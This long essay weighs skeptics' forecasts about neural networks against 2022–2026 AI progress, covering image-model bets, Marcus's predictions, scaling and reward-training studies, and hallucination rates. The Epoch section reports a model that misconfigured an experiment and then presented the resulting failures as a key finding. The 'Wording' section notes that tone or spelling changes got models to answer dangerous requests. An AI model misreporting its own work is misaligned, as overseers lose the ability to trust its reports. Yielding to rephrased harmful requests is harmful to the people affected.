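Alpöge contributed a good deal. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search, starting with an easier setting and then moving to one where he saw a chance to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The proof is very hard to learn from. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version was more than 250,000 pages long, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

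The Riemann hypothesis was one of several successes. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in a single year was four. Counterexamples, which can take more searching than reasoning, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

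## Predictions with dates: bets and published lists

Claims about what neural networks lack are much harder to score than proofs, which a program can check. "Neural networks cannot combine known parts" becomes a forecast only when someone specifies a test and a deadline.

The test must truly require the missing property. Levesque and colleagues thought that Winograd schemas required common sense, and then models with doubtful common sense scored 90%. There must also be no other way to pass, such as remembering the answers from the web or following a method that people wrote into the prompt. How much a pass shows depends on how likely it would have been without the property:

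$$\frac{P(\text{has it}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{lacks it}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{has it})}{P(\text{lacks it})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{has it})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{lacks it})}$$

Suppose a doubter thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a model has the property. If models with the property pass the test 90% of the time and models without it pass 45% of the time, a pass only doubles the odds, which raises the probability to 18%. If models without it pass just 1% of the time, a pass raises the probability to 91%.

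The deadline protects the doubter, since without one the next model might always succeed.

### A fox wearing lipstick

In 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from written descriptions. It often drew the right things in the wrong arrangement. When Scott Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube beside a yellow pyramid, it mixed up the shapes and colours. He expected a few months of research to fix this. Vitor, a reader of his blog, replied that such prompts require "an actual internal world model" and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general AI.

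They bet $100 on five prompts, which Alexander lists in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
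- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, the best image model available would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Gwern, a writer on AI, would settle disagreements.

These terms were more lenient than they look. If each picture has a chance p of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one in ten is right is

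$$1-(1-p)^{10}.$$

At p = 7%, this comes to 52%, so a model that gets 93% of its pictures wrong would still have about an even chance of winning the bet. At p = 20%, a model would win about 99% of the time.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | the same pictures | 1 | Surge AI |
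| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Imagen would not generate pictures of people, so he had replaced them with robots. Readers objected, and Alexander withdrew the claim after Surge AI, a data-labeling company, had its own raters check the pictures. The raters accepted only the cat. They rejected the llama because it had no clear bell on its tail, and the farmer because the robot didn't look much like one.

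Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were also too optimistic about the timing. They put the chance that a model would win the bet during 2023 at 90%, according to Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), but no model won it that year.

By the deadline, GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, though he had to allow for the picture's yellow tint before calling the basketball red.

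Vitor conceded in a comment under the post, saying he had been too pessimistic about progress, "but not by a lot". He said he would have won with a two-year deadline, which fits the scores in the table. He now thought the prompts had been a bit too easy, but he still saw combining instructions as one of the main struggles of current AI. He gave the example of asking Claude to add a small feature to a script. Claude described the changes well but returned a script half as long that didn't run.

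He also complained that he had never agreed to the robots, and that Alexander had announced results without consulting him. Alexander apologised in *Open Thread 390*.

### What the bet left open

Vitor's argument was a version of the older one about recombining parts. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* (September 2022), Marcus traced that older argument to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and wrote that when he said AI had hit a wall, he meant compositionality more than anything else.

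In 2025 Marcus granted that Alexander had won his bet but denied that this showed any general mastery. *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* argues that a company can fix a model's failures on any known set of prompts by training it on similar examples. Marcus asked GPT-4o for an image of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row.

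Alexander replied that GPT-4o did just as well on new prompts of about the same difficulty. One of his readers had suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, and found the result convincing. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4o had merely learned the five prompts. But Alexander had also reported that GPT-4o failed on a prompt of his own, which asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven holding a key.

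The two largely agreed that GPT-4o could draw a scene with a few elements but not one with many. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, while Marcus saw it as an inherent limit of language models. But Marcus's example mixes two difficulties, since a five-legged dog is hard to draw partly because the network was trained on so many pictures of dogs with four legs.

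Marcus then predicted that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He didn't define "easy", but in 2025 he had found half a dozen in less than an hour, so a fair test would be whether he can do that again.

### Seen and unseen combinations

Outsiders can't tell which combinations a commercial model saw in training. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) avoided this problem in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* by training their own networks. Each picture had two labelled attributes, such as colour and shape. With three colours and three shapes, the network trained on six of the nine combinations, then had to name the colour and shape in pictures of the other three.

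Accuracy was close to 100% on the combinations the network had seen. It fell by between 27% and 95% on combinations the network had not seen, although in every set of pictures it fell much less for at least one attribute.

More pictures of the same combinations hardly helped. In a harder version, where each colour appeared with only one shape, accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% after the researchers quadrupled the training data. Accuracy improved a great deal when the networks saw more varied combinations, and those that saw over three quarters of the possible combinations got more than 90% of the rest right in most tests.

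The vectors inside the networks suggest why. With varied data, the vector for a red square came close to being the sum of one vector for "red" and another for "square". If that holds exactly, the network can work out a combination it has never seen:

$$v(\text{blue square})=v(\text{blue circle})+v(\text{red square})-v(\text{red circle})$$

Uselis and colleagues proved that, in this ideal case and with sufficiently independent attribute vectors, a network that has seen each colour and each shape in two combinations can recognise all the other combinations. Their networks didn't develop this structure when the training data had little variety.

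They also tested large pretrained networks, including OpenAI's CLIP. These did better than the network trained from scratch, but still far from perfectly.

The result supports the doubters' view that adding more of the same data doesn't produce composition. It is weaker evidence that scaling will stall, because developers who collect more pictures from the web also collect new combinations, though slowly. Even in a set of 400 million pictures, words like "melted" and "apple" are rarely or never paired. And the tested networks recognise pictures, whereas the bet was about drawing them.

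### Marcus's list for GPT-4

On Christmas Day 2022, less than three months before GPT-4 came out, Marcus published seven predictions about it in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He had heard that GPT-4 had essentially the same design as GPT-3, so he expected it to lack internal models of how the world works and to fail in the same ways.

He was right that GPT-4 would still make foolish mistakes, reason unreliably and invent facts. He was also right that it would not be a general intelligence, and that aligning such systems with human values would remain unsolved. The prediction that has proved least accurate was that developers wouldn't be able to connect GPT-4 reliably to a database or a virtual assistant. In June 2023, OpenAI added a feature for calling other programs, and AI agents now operate other software routinely. The seventh prediction, that AGI will come from more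 structured systems with built-in knowledge, is still open. He expected historians looking back in 2043 to agree with it.

This is a good record, but it is weak evidence for the theory behind the predictions. GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT had all invented facts and made foolish mistakes, so anyone who expected the pattern to continue would have made most of the same predictions.

The list also gave no error rates, so the prediction that a model would "still" make a significant number of errors could describe one that fails half the time or one time in fifty. Before GPT-5 appeared, Marcus reissued the list with the new name and much of the wording unchanged, but predictions that fit both models can't measure the progress between them.

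### Predictions for 2025 and 2026

*25 AI Predictions for 2025, from Marcus on AI* groups its predictions by confidence. A year later, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions as correct.

About half of the 17 predictions concern what AI can do. He predicted that AGI would not arrive, that hallucinations and reasoning errors would continue, and that AI agents would be far from reliable outside narrow uses. The others concern profits, regulation, power consumption and jobs. Some were very safe, such as the prediction that copyright lawsuits would continue, so getting those right is weak evidence of foresight.

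An analyst who writes as davegoldblatt reviewed Marcus's whole record, extracting 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts. Claude and ChatGPT scored the claims against evidence up to March 2026 and found Marcus right more often than wrong, especially in his specific technical criticisms. The result is only suggestive because language models did the scoring. Criticisms of existing systems are also easier to get right than forecasts about future ones.

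Marcus's financial predictions have been less accurate. He doubted that OpenAI could raise another large sum, and admitted he had been "flat out wrong about investors" after it did so at a valuation of over $150 billion. He predicted with medium confidence that the valuations of major AI companies might start to fall in 2025. In his next list, he wrote that they might still rise first, but that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble. On 5 November 2026, during a sharp fall in share prices, Marcus (2026) wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped".

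Even a correct financial prediction would not support the theory about neural networks. Marcus himself predicted price wars between similar models, which can keep profits low no matter how capable the models become.

Marcus also predicted in his list for 2026 that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027, that household robots would remain mostly demonstrations, and that work on neurosymbolic systems would increase. The first prediction has held so far on most definitions of AGI. But nothing on the list suggested that AI would resolve dozens of famous mathematical problems that year. Marcus did predict that this list would be less accurate than the previous one, because researchers had become more open to new approaches.

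### Five tasks by 2029, ten by 2027

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI*. He named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029:

1. Watch a film and say accurately what is going on.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
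3. Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
4. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
5. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI managed three of the tasks. Marcus (2022) and a co-author repeated the challenge in *Fortune*, and other people contributed money that raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk didn't accept. In June 2024, two years after the original offer, Marcus added that a single system must do all three. This requirement is reasonable for a test of general intelligence, but it makes the test harder to pass.

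By December 2026, AI has come close on some of these. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can write very long, checkable mathematics, though Marcus's task is to translate any existing proof. On code, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on some easily checked software tasks that take a person years. At 90% reliability, it expected AI to be limited to tasks that take a person hours or days. So length is no longer the obstacle, but the "bug-free" requirement may be, and few human programmers would meet it either.

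Marcus did make a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027? A bet*, dated 30 December 2024, they dropped cooking from the five tasks and added six. AI must also write biographies and legal briefs without inventing anything, and learn almost any new video game within hours. With little or no human help, it must write Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays, and make Nobel-calibre discoveries.

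Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel. He would then get $2,000 for a charity of his choice, but he owes $20,000 if he loses, so he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. Marcus could therefore have accepted while thinking he would probably lose, and the two warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. They promised to donate their full amounts whatever happens, so the bet only decides who picks the charities.

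Seven of the tasks don't require prize-winning work, but Brundage would lose if AI did only those. In a post copied on the wiki page *Miles Brundage*, Alexander objects that Marcus's public statements suggest that AI does nothing like thinking, yet Marcus can win this bet even if AI makes a Nobel-calibre discovery. A win would therefore support Marcus's theory only weakly, while a loss would be strong evidence against it.

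A later clarification of the mathematics task requires success on 20 papers out of 20, so a system that succeeds on 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time.

Forecasters rated the two bets differently. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of beating Brundage. The same page gave a 96% chance that AI would complete more than two of Marcus's five tasks before 2030.

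### Enthusiasts by the same rule

People who expected scaling to succeed have also made many predictions that failed to come true on time. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025*, Marcus reports that Musk based this guess on how fast computing power was growing, and that an investor offered to raise a bet against Musk to $10 million. Marcus pointed out that he could have won by finding a single piece of intellectual work that the best people could do and AI couldn't.

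In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Newport reports in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that agents succeeded at programming but nothing similar appeared for other kinds of work. One agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a menu on a property website.

Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. In February 2026 its publisher, the AI Futures Project, estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. According to Vitor, Alexander had expected in 2020 that models would have 100 trillion parameters by about 2022. Kimi K3, a 2026 model, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

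| Prediction | Made | Outcome by December 2026 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitor: image models will fail at least three of the five prompts in June 2025 | June 2022 | Wrong | Theory |
| Marcus: GPT-4 will still invent facts and reason unreliably | December 2022 | Right | Theory and trend |
| Marcus: developers won't be able to connect GPT-4 reliably to other programs | December 2022 | Right at first, then overtaken | Mainly theory |
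| Marcus: no AGI in 2025 | January 2025 | Right | Theory and trend |
| Marcus: no system will do more than four of the ten Brundage tasks by the end of 2025 | January 2025 | Right by his own count | Theory and trend |
| Marcus: AI company valuations could start to fall in 2025 | January 2025 | Too early | Neither (financial) |
| Marcus: AI won't do three of the five tasks in 2029 | May 2022 | Open | Theory |
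| Marcus: AI will do fewer than eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 | December 2024 | Open | Mainly theory |
| Alexander: image models will pass at least three prompts by June 2025 | June 2022 | Right | Trend |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | April 2024 | Wrong | Trend |
| Altman: AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | January 2025 | Mostly wrong outside programming | Trend |
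| *AI 2027*: its forecasts for 2025 | April 2025 | Progress at about 65% of the predicted pace | Trend |

Most of the enthusiasts' failed predictions were wrong about timing. Image models learned to handle the five prompts, but not in 2023, and agents kept improving after 2025. A comment under the AI Futures Project's review cites OpenAI's own figures on a test of operating a computer, where GPT-5.2 scored 47% and GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 75%. These improvements are evidence against the expectation that scaling would stall, though the enthusiasts still got the dates wrong.

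The two sides' success rates aren't directly comparable, because it is harder to predict which new development will happen within a year than to predict that an existing problem will persist. State of AI Report, an annual review that tends to predict new developments, has graded 69 of its forecasts and counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Marcus's success rate for his high-confidence predictions in 2025 was 94%.

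### How rarely the doubt became a forecast

Fodor and Pylyshyn offered no test for future machines. Bender and Koller offered several, as did Chollet, and Levesque and colleagues gave expected scores, but none of them set a deadline. The 2019 estimate of how much text a network needs to learn grammar had no deadline either.

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) is his seventh review of them.

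Only one of the doubters' predictions in the table had a clear test, a deadline that has passed and an agreed outside judge. It was a $100 bet by Vitor, a blog commenter, who lost. Marcus says he stayed out of it because he thought it was "a stupid bet". He offered enthusiasts other bets, but Musk ignored his offers and Alexander turned down the one about GPT-4's failures.

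## Whether size or later additions did the work

Developers could win those bets with any kind of system, but much of the theory-driven doubt was specifically about networks that learned from more and more text. Doubters expected such networks to stop improving, and the developers of today's models did much more than add text.

Scaling in the narrow sense means using more parameters, text and computation to train a network that still learns only to predict the next token. The scaling laws of 2020 describe this kind of scaling. The broad sense covers putting more computation into any general method of learning or search, including training on rewards for correct answers and letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* defends scaling in the broad sense, since it recommends search and learning in general.

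Someone may doubt only that text prediction alone leads to reasoning, or may doubt more broadly that any neural network will reason unless people build in symbols and rules. The success of reasoning models like o3 is compatible with the narrower doubt but counts against the broader one.

The table sorts some well-known successes by what people added to a pretrained network.

| Addition | Success | Narrow scaling? | Wide scaling? |
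|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3 scored 88.3% on Winograd schemas | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts that break a task into parts | code-davinci-002 went from 16% to 99.7% on SCAN's longer commands | Partly | Partly |
| Rewards for correct answers, long chains of thought | o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-4o had scored 5% | No | Yes |
| Running code | Several models solved the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi by writing a program | No | Disputed |
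| A proof checker | Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis | No | Disputed |

How well these additions work depends on the underlying network. An older model did much worse with the same SCAN prompts. When a result needs both a strong network and an addition, there is no single correct way to divide the credit, but researchers can hold one fixed and vary the other.

### What pretraining achieved by itself

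In November 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said that several models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Three months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the closest thing to a test of narrow scaling among the well-known models of the time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), it was the company's largest chat model yet and answered without first working through a chain of reasoning. The table compares GPT-4.5 with its predecessor, GPT-4o, and with o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason.

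| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

Of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, GPT-4o solved about 3, GPT-4.5 about 11 and o3-mini about 26. GPT-4.5 clearly improved on GPT-4o, but reasoning training helped o3-mini, a smaller model, far more. On factual questions, o3-mini did much worse than both. Pretraining seems to be the main source of knowledge, while reasoning training helps most with long calculations.

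The two coding tests support opposite conclusions. On SWE-Lancer, GPT-4.5 solved three times as many tasks as o3-mini. But *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that OpenAI's deep research, an agent that does multi-step internet research, solved around 48%.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Big Technology that GPT-4.5 was proof that scaling could continue. He also said that a model needs knowledge before it can learn to reason. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm* reports that he thought GPT-4.5 performed about as well as expected.

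Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's size or how much computation it used. OpenAI also changed the network's design and trained it further on human examples and ratings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. GPT-4.5 was so expensive to run that OpenAI wasn't sure it would keep offering it to developers. Still, the scores count against both the idea that scaling hit a hard ceiling in 2024 and the idea that larger pretraining runs were all anyone needed.

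The contributions are even harder to separate in later models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model jointly to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

### Whether rewards add abilities

To train a reasoning model, developers typically have it write several answers to a problem with a known solution. A program checks the answers, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This might teach the model new methods, or only make the model use methods from pretraining more often.

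Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to determine whether training on rewards adds abilities to a model. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on rewards, using problems in mathematics, programming and geometry with pictures. Each model got many attempts at each problem, 1,024 in some tests. If the rewards add abilities, the trained model should eventually solve problems that its base model never solves.

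Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has written n answers to a problem and c of them are right, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random are all wrong. If one of four answers is right, three of the six possible pairs leave it out, so pass@2 is 50%.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of mathematics problems.

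| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps of training on rewards | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training on rewards more than doubled the score with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model did about as well or better. On a separate test of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, including all 19 that the trained version solved. Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success. When the researchers read its correct answers to 25 questions that it usually got wrong, they found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them.

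Yue and colleagues concluded that the rewards make a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but narrow the range of problems it can solve. The evidence for narrowing is weaker, at least in this table. After 150 steps, the trained model was still slightly ahead on MATH500 with 256 attempts, and a clear loss on Omni-MATH appeared only with longer training.

The way the rewards work helps explain why they add so little. In one common method, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the answer more or less likely according to

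$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If all the answers in a group are wrong, each reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get every answer in a group of eight wrong 92% of the time. It therefore learns very slowly from the problems that would extend its abilities most.

A curriculum that orders problems by difficulty can avoid this problem, because the model practises on problems it sometimes solves before it meets harder ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position to Yue and colleagues. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would let a model surpass its base model. They also found that training on a stronger model's chains of thought raised the success rate regardless of how many attempts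 they allowed.

Counting attempts also understates how much reliability matters. If a task has 20 steps and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 99%, the chance of completing the task rises from about one in a million to 82%. The trained model can then usually complete a task that its base model would almost never complete, even though it may have learned no new kind of step.

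If Yue and colleagues are right, these base models had already learned to solve competition problems, though unreliably, by predicting text. That would give more of the credit to pretraining and be evidence against the view that predicting text cannot lead to reasoning. But they tested fairly small models, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the base versions of the leading commercial models.

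### Marcus's claim of vindication

Marcus has argued since the 1990s for neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit symbols and rules. In his view, networks learn well but generalise badly, while symbolic programs generalise well but don't learn. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he said that events had proved him right.

Marcus bases his case on models' use of tools. In 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a "code interpreter", which let the model write and run Python programs. Python works on explicit symbols, so Marcus counts the combination as neurosymbolic, as does Chollet. Marcus points out that when Apple's researchers found that models failed on the Tower of Hanoi, the models could not run code. In his own tests, ChatGPT without code made a crossword grid containing "RCRCT" and gave the word as "REACT", while o3 with code made good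 grids.

He was most impressed by a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4, which showed scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions. He writes that more training computation brought smaller and smaller gains, while tools raised the score dramatically. He admits that the units on the computation axis weren't clear, so the chart is weak evidence of how quickly the gains were shrinking, but better evidence that tools helped.

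Models now routinely run programs, so Marcus was right that adding symbolic tools would be useful, and some prominent researchers were wrong. Marcus recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2018 that recent progress came from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside".

Whether this vindicates Marcus's theory depends partly on what counts as symbolic AI. Marcus also counts searching through several solutions, combining their results, and training on data generated by rules as ideas borrowed from symbolic AI. But search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends in *The Bitter Lesson*, so both of them can claim the same model as a success. Scientific American quotes Sutton as saying that "the bitter lesson still applies to today's AI" and that adding a handcrafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

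In such a system, the interpreter runs the program exactly, but the network decides that a program would help, writes it and uses the result. Writing a program requires using variables and combining operations, the kind of thing Marcus thought networks couldn't learn to do reliably. He replies that the code is astonishingly good on familiar problems but often flawed on unfamiliar ones. His reply is harder to defend after 2026, when models helped resolve dozens of famous open problems.

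Models have also needed tools less than Marcus's argument implies. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which he counts as neurosymbolic, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad using formal proof checking. The language models that reached gold-medal standard a year later wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker.

Marcus wrote that adding an interpreter to a language model might not lead to AGI, and that neurosymbolic methods were probably necessary but not sufficient. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus again reject the idea that scaling is enough, and point to persistent problems with symbolic reasoning in large models.

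### Symbols without built-in rules

Griffiths and colleagues argue instead that this progress shows networks have learned to do much of what symbol systems do, without anyone building in the rules. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure absent from its training data. Later models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in training. They are also increasingly fluent in programming languages, which are themselves symbol systems.

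They attribute this to training data that comes from symbolic systems such as grammar and computer code. By learning to predict this data, a network learns to approximate those systems. On this account, grammar and logic describe the problem the network has to solve, but it solves the problem with weighted sums.

Design may also matter, since a transformer's attention works much like a conventional program looking something up in memory. But Griffiths and colleagues also cite evidence that new designs aren't enough, because networks trained only on perfectly systematic data may still fail to generalise systematically. They partly credit scale and partly credit training that rewards recombination or gives networks practice at it.

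Their account fits the olympiad results better than Marcus's does, since models became much better at long proofs without outside tools. The results don't show that learned symbol use is as reliable as a program, which is why developers still give models interpreters and proof checkers. The successes give some support to the narrow doubt, because developers got much more out of models by going beyond text prediction, but they are stronger evidence against the view that a network needs built-in rules before it can reason.

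### Guessing

Some weaknesses that doubters predicted remain in late 2026. For example, models often make up an answer when they don't know the right one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings.

These rates cover only questions that the model did not answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and has a rate of 59%, it gives a wrong answer to about 24 of the other 40 and declines to answer about 16. In October the same firm had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

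GPT-4.5's results suggest that larger pretraining runs don't stop models from guessing. On SimpleQA, it answered 62.5% of questions correctly and 37.1% incorrectly, and declined to answer only 0.4%. GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and 61.8% incorrectly, and declined none. GPT-4.5 made fewer errors because it had learned more facts, but it still guessed on nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

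Marcus has a good claim to have predicted the problem. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he argued that networks need something like a database that keeps individuals separate from kinds. Without one, a network might credit a particular novelist with a prize that similar novelists have won. He called such overgeneralisation "an inevitable downside".

The word "inevitable" looks too strong, given that rates among leading models range from 4% to 59%. The theory doesn't explain this spread, and how developers train and test models may be a better explanation. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

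### Research and other open-ended work

Models are also uneven at work that requires judgment. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's style. The researchers had to drop a simpler chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually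 did it acceptably on the first try.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a November follow-up that tested newer models, reports that none of the six met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's index of benchmark results and are nearly tied on it, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the work tasks.

AI agents are also weak at inventing new methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to find an improvement in machine learning as good as one in a recent paper that the models hadn't seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a larger experiment in which 936 agents wrote studies and reviewed each other's work for twelve weeks. They were good at finding mistakes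 but had few new ideas.

Models are also inconsistent on business tasks. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 57.8% of tasks in all five attempts, the best result of any model tested. If all the tasks were equally hard, a model would need about a 90% chance of success on each attempt to get that score.

No theory predicted this pattern in detail. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that digital programs cannot tell the essential from the accidental. Mistaking a badly chosen limit for a discovery is an error of that kind, but he expected programs to run into trouble long before they could design an experiment. The best match is the recent claim in *ARC-AGI-3* that models reason well where they have a lot of knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly. Training on rewards would produce this pattern, since a program can easily check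 a sum but cannot easily judge whether a research question is interesting.

Users notice the difference too. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the model's remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. Tests can still show high rates of guessing, because those rates leave out every question the model gets right. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants.

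### Wording

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument implies that a network would handle one sentence well and fail on a closely related one. Griffiths and colleagues report that current language models are no longer extremely sensitive to wording or formatting. However, they cite studies in which a change of tone, a misspelling or a change of capitalization led models to give unsafe answers to dangerous requests. They describe this as "more piecemeal than systematic", which is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn predicted in 1988.

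The studies predate the models of late 2026. Safety training may also be a special case, since developers add it after pretraining and can't cover every way of phrasing a request. People aren't fully systematic either. Griffiths and colleagues note that both people and language models are worse at judging whether an argument is logically valid when their knowledge of the world interferes.

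## Surveys of researchers: theoretical views and expectations of scale

Critics such as Marcus and Bender held theories about what neural networks lack and also expected the networks to fall short. Well-known critics aren't a representative sample, so their writings don't show whether researchers in general who held such theories also expected this. The best direct evidence comes from a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the survey in May and June 2022, about five months before ChatGPT appeared, and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022).

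### What NLP researchers thought in 2022

The survey received 480 responses. The published results cover the 327 people who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all researchers who met that criterion. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement on a four-point scale with no neutral option, then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

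| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure, such as syntax | 50% | 31–38% |
| Some important problems will require strong inductive biases designed by experts | 51% | 32–39% |
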